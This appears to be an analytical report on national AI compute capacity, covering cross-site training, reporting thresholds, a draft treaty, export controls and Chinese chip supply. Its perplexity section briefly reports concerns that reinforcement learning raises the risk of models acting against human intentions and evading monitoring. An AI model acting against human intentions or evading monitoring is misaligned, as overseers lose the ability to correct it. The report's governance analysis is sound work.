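In October 2026, WhiteFiber began selling access to two data centres as a single cluster. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes this as a response to limits on power, land and permits. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) says Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions. But a cluster of more than 100,000 chips can still fit on one site, as Colossus 2 did in August with about 440,000.

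#### What analysts infer

Analysts think companies train across sites more often than they announce. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have worked out how, citing fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* points to Google's data centres around Council Bluffs and Omaha, where three sites are about 15 miles apart, a fourth is about 50 miles away, and Google is adding fast fibre links. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly on one campus. If the buildings did share a campus, the run would count as single-site under a definition that treats a campus as one site.

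These inferences are plausible, but contracts and maps show only what a company could do. The lack of announced multi-site runs is weak evidence that companies can't train across sites. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, staying in one data centre has been easier, so developers had little reason to split a run even if they could.

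### Methods that exchange updates rarely

Developers without fast links can let each site train alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023:

1. Each site starts from the same weights and trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps.

2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find its total change.

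3. The sites average their changes and apply the result with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates.

4. All the sites start again from the new weights.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the 1.6 seconds from the earlier example averages about 3 milliseconds per step. But the sites still have to send everything at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues and cuts each value to 4 bits. Epoch AI puts the combined saving at about 100-fold over ordinary data parallelism.

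The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to changes from sites that have processed more text. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions on links of only 2–5 gigabits per second, over 20 times faster than conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

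#### The cost in quality

Between exchanges, the copies of the model diverge, and the average of their changes becomes a worse guide to the best update. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of communicating less, since more steps between exchanges make the model worse.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates from an earlier study that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 participants would give a factor of 6. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found almost no loss with eight groups of chips, for models with up to 9 billion parameters. One of its larger tests trained 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times less than a frontier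 run. Until someone publishes a larger test, an analyst should assume that eight sites using such a method are worth between two-thirds and all of their combined compute.

Cutting the number of bits also has risks. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fibre and found that a small model needed 5 bits per value and could still train if it missed 2% of exchanges. A 70-million-parameter language model could use one bit per value early in training, but rare errors in the few bits that set the scale of the other values ended the run. All the models were far too small to show what a frontier model would need.

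#### The largest runs

Startups have used methods of this kind to combine computers over the internet. Their largest pretraining runs by the end of 2025, which included INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Consilience (40 billion), used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in October 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 800 to 8,000 times as much.

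A larger model, Covenant-72B, was still in training at the end of 2025. Its network delivered 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. In April 2026, Google announced a 12-billion-parameter model that is a stronger demonstration of training between real data centres, but Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters.

The compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, it would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, because small developers would struggle to gather enough chips. It doesn't expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. So if one owner has several medium-sized data centres in a country, these methods are a realistic way to train with more compute than the country's largest cluster provides, though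 nobody has shown them working at that scale.

The startup Prime Intellect has also run reinforcement learning over the internet, using more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

### China's Future Network Test Facility

In December 2025, China opened the Future Network Test Facility, a research network that connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, which sells data centre services, repeats a claim from Chinese media that data centres on the network reach 98% of the efficiency of a single site. There appears to be no public test report behind this figure.

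The project's director, Liu Yunjie, gave the South China Morning Post two more specific results. The first was that a training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. This compares the new network with a worse one. Supporting the 98% claim would require showing that the same chips in one data centre take about 15.7 seconds per step. Introl doesn't give that measurement, the number of chips or how far apart they were.

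The second result was a transfer of 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in under 1.6 hours:

72 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds = 10^11 bits per second

That is 100 gigabits per second. In 16 seconds, such a link could carry 16-bit updates for only 100 billion parameters, which is too few for ordinary data parallelism to have produced the training result. The training test must have used faster links, compressed updates, less frequent exchanges or another way of dividing the model. Liu's figure of 699 days for the transfer over the ordinary internet assumes a connection of under 10 megabits per second.

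Nvidia's 96% makes a figure of 98% believable for some model and some number of chips, but it is not a reason to raise China's national compute frontier. Even if VNET, Horinger and Envision's campus at Ulanqab could train together without loss, they would have about 252,000 H100-equivalents, 17% of Colossus 2. They also seem to have different owners, who would have to agree to share a training run.

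### Which figure to report

A country's largest site will probably become a less useful measure of its training capacity as power runs short. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, and expect that companies may increasingly spread runs over several locations to get around the power limit. The measure would then have to move towards the total of the connected sites. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid already take over 55 months. But it expects companies to keep preferring one large campus while they can, since a divided run has more points of failure and needs permits in more places. It thinks they will mostly split clusters of over 10 gigawatts.

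For now, the main figure should remain the peak FLOP/s of the country's largest site. An analyst should replace it with the total for the largest linked group of sites only if one developer can use all the sites at once and there is evidence of a large training run across them. The analyst should then reduce that total by the measured loss of speed, such as the 4% in Nvidia's test, and by any loss of quality if the sites exchange updates rarely. If a group crosses a border, only the part inside the country counts.

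When sites have a suitable link but there is no proof that they have trained a model together, their combined peak FLOP/s belongs beside the main figure, with the speed of the link and the source of the claim. This applies to Microsoft's Fairwater sites but not to Huawei's two sites, where there is no evidence of a suitable link.

A company's total computing capacity across all its sites in the country is an upper limit on what it could use for training if it connected them all and stopped all other work. An analyst shouldn't report this total as the national compute frontier, even if it is several times the capacity of the company's largest site, as OpenAI's was at the end of 2025.

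## Using cluster size in reporting rules and international agreements

A government can impose a legal duty based on a cluster's speed or on the amount of computation in a training run. A speed threshold, in FLOP/s, applies to whoever holds the hardware, even if nobody has trained anything on it, while a training threshold, in FLOP, applies to the developer of a particular model. An analyst can compare a national compute frontier directly with a speed threshold, and can relate it to a training threshold by calculating how long the country's fastest cluster would take to reach that threshold.

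Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use compute because it is known before training. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure compute by examining operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.

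### The American cluster threshold

The main example of a speed threshold is in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the federal government. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition, the order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

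The order didn't specify a number format, as DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted. The table shows how many H100s are needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s under each reading, and which countries had a known site above that threshold in late 2026.

| Reading | Peak rate per H100 (FLOP/s) | H100s needed | Countries with a known site above the line |
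|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 | United States, Malaysia, China |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 | The same, plus Indonesia and (just) Norway |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 | The same, plus Australia and Portugal |

The phrase "single data centre" is ambiguous too. If it means one building, neither VNET's campus nor Horinger meets the threshold on either dense reading, because their largest buildings have about 36,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents.

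These details could have decided whether anyone had to report. Epoch AI's trend line puts the world's largest site in August 2024 at 93,000 H100-equivalents, which is just below the threshold at 16-bit precision and almost twice the threshold at 8-bit precision.

The order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the speed threshold would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, and a slower cluster of about 11,000 H100s would do so in 262 days, the sensible maximum for a run. If the government measured cluster speed at 16-bit precision, clusters of between 11,000 and 101,000 H100s could therefore host a reportable run even though the clusters themselves didn't have to be reported.

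#### The proposed Commerce rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version of these duties in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal added the words "without sparsity", which ruled out the lowest reading. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre condition, so several linked buildings could count as one cluster.

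The proposal still didn't name a number format, so the threshold could be 101,000 H100s or half that, depending on the format. The 4-bit mode of newer chips might lower it further. The proposal did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, the basic step of neural network arithmetic, counts as two operations. The H100 rates in the table use the same convention. Counting the step as one operation would have doubled the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

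Owners would have notified the bureau each quarter of clusters and training runs above the thresholds, including any they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about security, safety tests and who held the models' weights, and they would have had 30 days to reply. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that answering would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

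The rule would have covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Some reported clusters could therefore have been abroad, and an official using the reports to find the American compute frontier would have had to exclude them. Outside analysts would have gained little, because the bureau planned to keep the answers confidential.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the Commerce rule was still a proposal. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of mid-August 2026, and many of the binding rules came from state law. A narrower reporting duty could still apply, so anyone advising the owner of a large cluster should check the current rules of federal agencies and of the state where the cluster is located.

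### How quickly clusters reach the training thresholds

Thresholds in FLOP have lasted better. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on providers of such models. American state laws on frontier models, such as California's, use 10^26. The table applies the formula for training compute to the 16-bit dense peaks of five sites. The last column uses the 13% utilisation that Reflection achieved with its Beam model.

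| Site | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 5 hours | 2 days | 6 days |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 2.2 days | 22 days | 68 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 3.5 days | 35 days | 109 days |
| Sines, Portugal | 9 days | 90 days | 278 days |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 54 days | 536 days | 1,650 days |

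Both Chinese sites could pass either threshold in a run of ordinary length, even at low utilisation, so the thresholds don't separate American from Chinese capacity. They still show which countries could host a regulated training run. Isambard-AI could pass the European threshold in under two months but couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP within 262 days.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer singles out the leaders. GPT-4, the first model above it, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and developers had trained about 30 models above the threshold by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty.

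The location of a cluster also matters less for a training threshold than for a speed threshold. The European rule applies to models that companies offer in the EU, so a developer can't avoid it by training on a cluster in another country. A domestic speed threshold may not cover hardware that a foreign company runs abroad.

### A draft treaty with a cluster limit

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would have a separate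 limit of 10^23 FLOP, because many developers have already released models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

The draft reinforces these training limits with a limit on computing speed. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit equals 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/6,300 of the threshold in the American order. Sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own, cost around $500,000 in 2025.

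The speed limit is meant to make large secret runs too slow to be worthwhile. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. (The draft gives about a week for 10^22, which requires the chips to run at their full peak.)

The draft also avoids the American order's problem with number formats. It defines an H100-equivalent as 990 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, or a score of 15,840 on a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's dense operations per second by the number of bits in each input:

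990 × 16 = 15,840

An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 bits, but a measure that weights each operation by its bit length counts the 8-bit ones half as much, so the score hardly changes. A government that wants a speed threshold can remove most of the ambiguity by adopting this measure.

#### How inspectors would check compliance

Each country would have 120 days to register its covered clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

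A register can't show what the chips are doing. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would pass 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour and Horinger in eight and a half hours, so hundreds of banned runs could fit between two updates of the register. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and requires a facility to shut down if they can't verify its use. The long-term hope is for tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow fewer inspections.

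The best method for finding hardware that a country has left off the register depends on the size of the cluster. With chips as efficient as those at Stargate Abilene, a cluster at the American threshold would need about 41 megawatts on the 8-bit reading and 81 on the 16-bit one. With Huawei's chips, it would need 105 or 210 megawatts. Satellite images and power records have a fair chance of revealing such sites, especially those over 100 megawatts.

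They would be almost useless for enforcing a limit of 16 H100s, because that many chips use only about 20 kilowatts, less than a fifth of what one rack of recent chips draws. At this scale, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to the buyer, carry out inspections at short notice, and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The draft cites arms control precedents, including hundreds of on-site inspections under the START I treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of over 700 nuclear facilities. It acknowledges that these examples show such inspections are feasible but don't show that they would work for AI. Clusters above 16 H100s probably far outnumber nuclear facilities, which is one reason the draft requires countries to merge these clusters into fewer sites.

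Belfield proposes a less drastic system. Governments would first require companies to report large data centres and frontier training runs, and an international agency modelled on the IAEA would then check that each country's rules worked. Countries without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced chips. Auditors of the largest data centres could receive anonymised usage reports. One suggested check is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Such a system would need to cover only the five to ten biggest companies, so satellite images and power records would be much more useful than under MIRI's limit.

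### Objections to compute thresholds

A cluster-size threshold meant to cover only a few leading companies must rise as hardware improves. Colossus 2 already has about 15 times the speed that the American order required owners to report, and the record speed for a single site has been growing 3.3-fold a year. But if the threshold is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, it must fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that capability each year.

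Belfield wants extra scrutiny for a handful of frontier systems and expects the threshold to rise. MIRI wants to prevent any dangerous model, so it would have to tighten its limits over time. Officials can revise a threshold in either direction, but they first have to decide which purpose it serves. The American order required the Commerce Department to update its definitions, and the head of MIRI's proposed technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days.

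Algorithmic progress is a very serious problem for an indefinite ban. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single H100 in about two and a half years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the same reduction would be needed in 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps, and the draft cites an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

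MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well, including research on better training methods, more efficient chips and distributed training. MIRI calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary, and argues that they are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The cluster limit wouldn't last long without them, but checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips. An outdated threshold is less of a problem for reporting rules, because if it is a year out of date, the government only gets too many or too few reports.

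A developer could also avoid a threshold by splitting its hardware into sites that each fall below it. This was easy under the American order, which counted only machines in a single data centre. The Commerce proposal would have covered some split clusters, but only those with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, and Google has trained a model across four regions on links of 2–5 gigabits per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines this kind of evasion and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

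MIRI's definition covers any chips that work together over a network, however slow, but they are hard to detect. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation takes about 290 H100s, which a developer could divide among 19 sites of legal size for a little over $9 million. Slow links would reduce efficiency, but probably not enough to make this impractical. MIRI's *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026) acknowledges that indirect methods of verification are hard to secure against deliberate evasion, especially as algorithms and distributed training improve, and therefore recommends research on secure chips.

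Limits on training don't affect models that already exist. If one of them proved dangerous, governments would also have to control who runs it. This is an argument in the draft treaty for acting early, because controls on running models would be more invasive than limits on training. A speed threshold has an advantage here over a training threshold because it covers a cluster whatever its owner uses it for, but many of the registered clusters would never train a large model.

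MIRI's limit is also far lower than needed to prevent training runs as large as recent frontier runs. Sixteen H100s would take about 2,500 years to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. MIRI defends the margin by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need and that better algorithms will reduce that margin. University laboratories, among others, would have to move their hardware into monitored facilities even if their work was harmless.

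Countries that didn't join a pause could keep developing AI. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter AI projects in other countries. This is plausible while so few companies can make the chips, but it depends on American and Chinese cooperation. The draft says that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

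The early steps are more realistic. MIRI suggests both countries begin by tracking chips at home, then periodically tell each other about the hardware behind their most important AI systems and give notice of major training runs. A shared method for measuring each country's largest clusters would be useful at that stage, even if no limit followed.

### Perplexity as an alternative yardstick

In late 2026, the debate over pacing AI development turned to a measure of the model instead of the hardware. Pachocki proposed that developers compare their pretraining loss (log-perplexity). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's data. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross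 each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

The main advantage of a loss threshold over a compute threshold is that it reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes one commenter, Tenobrus, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. In OpenAI's own data, for example, Cotra and colleagues measured a sharp acceleration from early 2026, but the record for a single site kept growing at roughly its earlier rate, so officials watching only the largest clusters would have seen no sign of the change.

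Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) details.

First, loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 compared with 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, before o3.

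Second, a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

Third, companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

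Davidmanheim adds that comparing companies is a problem because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but one uses 30% more tokens, that model's average loss per token will be 23% lower, and it will appear closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would correct this.

Limits on cluster speed share some of these weaknesses. Much of the work in reinforcement learning can run on separate machines, so a cap on the largest cluster would also push developers towards reinforcement learning. A limit on total training FLOP is better in this respect if it counts the FLOP used in reinforcement learning, as both the Commerce proposal and MIRI's draft do.

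Kaplan would keep pretraining loss but also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures reflect the risks that worry both companies more closely than FLOP/s does. But outsiders can't obtain them without the developer's cooperation, and most become available only after much of the training is over. A government can estimate a cluster's speed while the cluster is under construction and could use that estimate to decide which sites to inspect before a run begins.

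## Raising or lowering a country's frontier

To raise its national compute frontier, a country needs enough chips, memory, power and money for a single site, and enough time to build there. The scarcest of these limits the frontier. In the United States, the scarcest are power and building time, and in China they are chips and the memory inside them. Most other countries run short of money first, and then need American permission to import chips.

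### The scarcest input

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has about 6% of that computing power. A rich American company can therefore buy enough chips for a record-breaking site, but getting a large grid connection can take more than four and a half years. Memory is also in short supply, and Nvidia plans to put less of it in next year's flagship chip. The memory shortage limits the industry's total chip supply more than it limits the size of the largest site.

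China has plenty of electricity but is short of AI chips. Huawei, its leading maker of them, will produce only about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 60% of Colossus 2's total, and many customers have to share them. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips.

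For a middle power, the price of chips alone is a serious obstacle. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit peak. Matching Colossus 2 would take:

1,475,000 ÷ 2.275 ≈ 648,000 chips

648,000 × $40,000 ≈ $26 billion

CNAS finds that outside the ten biggest spenders, governments rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars of investment in sovereign AI. Spending $300 million on B300s, before paying for buildings, networks and power, would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of Colossus 2.

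### How export controls act on the measure

American export controls limit the quality and number of chips that Chinese companies can import, as well as the equipment and parts available to Chinese chipmakers.

In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. Until the H200 was approved, the best chip Nvidia could sell there was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. A cluster of H20s therefore needs over six times as many chips as a cluster of H200s to reach the same peak FLOP/s, with more connections between them and more parts that can fail.

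Limits on the number of chips work through licences for particular buyers. These limits affect a country's frontier because even very good chips raise it only if one site gets enough of them.

Controls on equipment act more slowly. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chip fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

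#### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit on Huawei. It consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor, with thousands of tiny wires between them. Ordinary memory is cheaper but delivers data much more slowly.

The United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024. Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months of that year, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's production this year. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed relative to an H100.

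| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | About 880,000 |

The chips with Chinese-made HBM add up to about 121,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the size of China's largest site, VNET's campus at Ulanqab. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output for the year would therefore be enough for one more site of that size, plus a large number of 950PRs. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's, so it would probably make a poor training chip, although its peak FLOP/s counts in full toward a cluster's total.

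The smuggling estimate is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue. Estimates of total production also differ. McGuire assumed one million chips for 2026 in his central case and two million in his high case. Huawei's output is still at most about 4% of Nvidia's by all these estimates, and 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

A small share of the world's AI chip output is enough to build a very large cluster. If Huawei installed all the AI chips it makes in 2026 at one site, China's frontier would rise sevenfold and pass Malaysia's. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, the cluster would need about 1,800 megawatts of IT power, nearly 50% more than Colossus 2 has.

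### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in 2027 and again in late 2028. SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make defects more expensive. Nvidia is also making larger packages, and its dies are better. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's best chip is now about 7 times as fast as Huawei's on 4-bit numbers and will be 17.5 times as fast next year.

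Epoch AI also breaks down the gap in total output, counting only the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. It multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory makers are catching up quickly, but as memory supply improves, Huawei's slower chips become the main limit. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That is less than Colossus 2 has now and about a quarter the size of the largest American sites planned for that year.

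By 2030, Huawei could be making far more chips than one large cluster needs. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but a site as large as today's Colossus 2 would need at most an eighth of Huawei's output.

Smuggling could also let a country match the largest foreign cluster without closing the gap in total chip output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. That would be enough for two sites larger than any now planned in the United States, though smuggling on that scale would cost over $40 billion and is very unlikely.

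#### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term answer to the limits on SMIC is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits vertically. Huawei is using it first in phone chips and expects the first Ascend chip with stacked circuits in 2030. It hopes that by 2031 two layers of 5-nanometre-class circuits will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and run cool. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work at the same defect rate. If Huawei joined dies without testing them, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of the two-layer AI chips. Testing the dies first would avoid much of that loss, but Huawei would still have to discard about seven out of eight AI dies.

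China has an advantage in packaging, and American controls don't cover most of the tools for joining two layers, but they do cover some of the tools Huawei would need to improve yields or add a third layer. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack more advanced circuits in 2028, so LogicFolding looks more likely to help Huawei keep improving than to help it overtake Nvidia.

### What three million H200s would add

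In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire estimated the effect of exporting three million in 2026. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the total is easy to calculate:

3,000,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits

That is about twice the peak of Colossus 2 and 3.4 times Huawei's total output for 2026. McGuire concluded that China would get more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make in any single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's later forecast for chips with Chinese HBM supports this.

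The effect on the frontier depends on how many of the chips go to one site. Matching VNET would take only about 123,000 H200s, or 4% of the total, while matching Colossus 2 would take about half. McGuire considered an equal split among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which would give each company 750,000 chips. If a company put all of its chips in one data centre, that data centre would have about six times VNET's capacity. It would have been nearly three times the size of the world's largest data centre when McGuire wrote, but by the end of November 2026 it would have been half the size of Colossus 2 and just outside the world's top five.

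The chips would also need a site with enough power. 750,000 chips would draw around 940 megawatts, at about 1.25 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. That is more than four times VNET's IT power. A company without a site under construction would probably have to spread its chips over several data centres at first.

#### What reached China in 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, formally changed the policy in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

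ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 per company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, those chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the power to run them.

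Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China in the autumn. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October and no plans for more. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. Few of the chips had arrived by July, so most of the 600,000 should appear in that quarter's sales, but $2.4 billion would then come to only $4,000 per chip. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sales, or the figure for chips in Hong Kong is too high.

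The deliveries didn't change China's national compute frontier. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, the total would have been 3% of McGuire's scenario, and no company would have had more than a twelfth of VNET's capacity. Even a full allowance of 100,000 chips on one site would have had slightly lower peak FLOP/s than VNET, though it might have trained models faster because Nvidia's software is better. Unlike a national total, an allowance for each company therefore limits the largest cluster, provided that the companies don't pool their chips.

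### Country caps and Gulf agreements

The Biden administration tried to limit chip exports to most of the world with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it issued a few days before leaving office. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its three tiers of countries: eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and the rest had caps on imported computing power.

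The basic cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP) through 2027. An H100 counts for 15,840 units, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. Malaysia's largest campus alone now has nearly twelve times that many H100-equivalents.

However, the cap didn't cover every chip in a country. Under BIS guidance, a company would stop drawing on the national allowance once it was approved as a "validated end user". A large American cloud provider with this status could have built a very large site in a capped country, while local companies without it shared what was left of the allowance. The policy would therefore have influenced who owned the largest cluster at least as much as how large it was.

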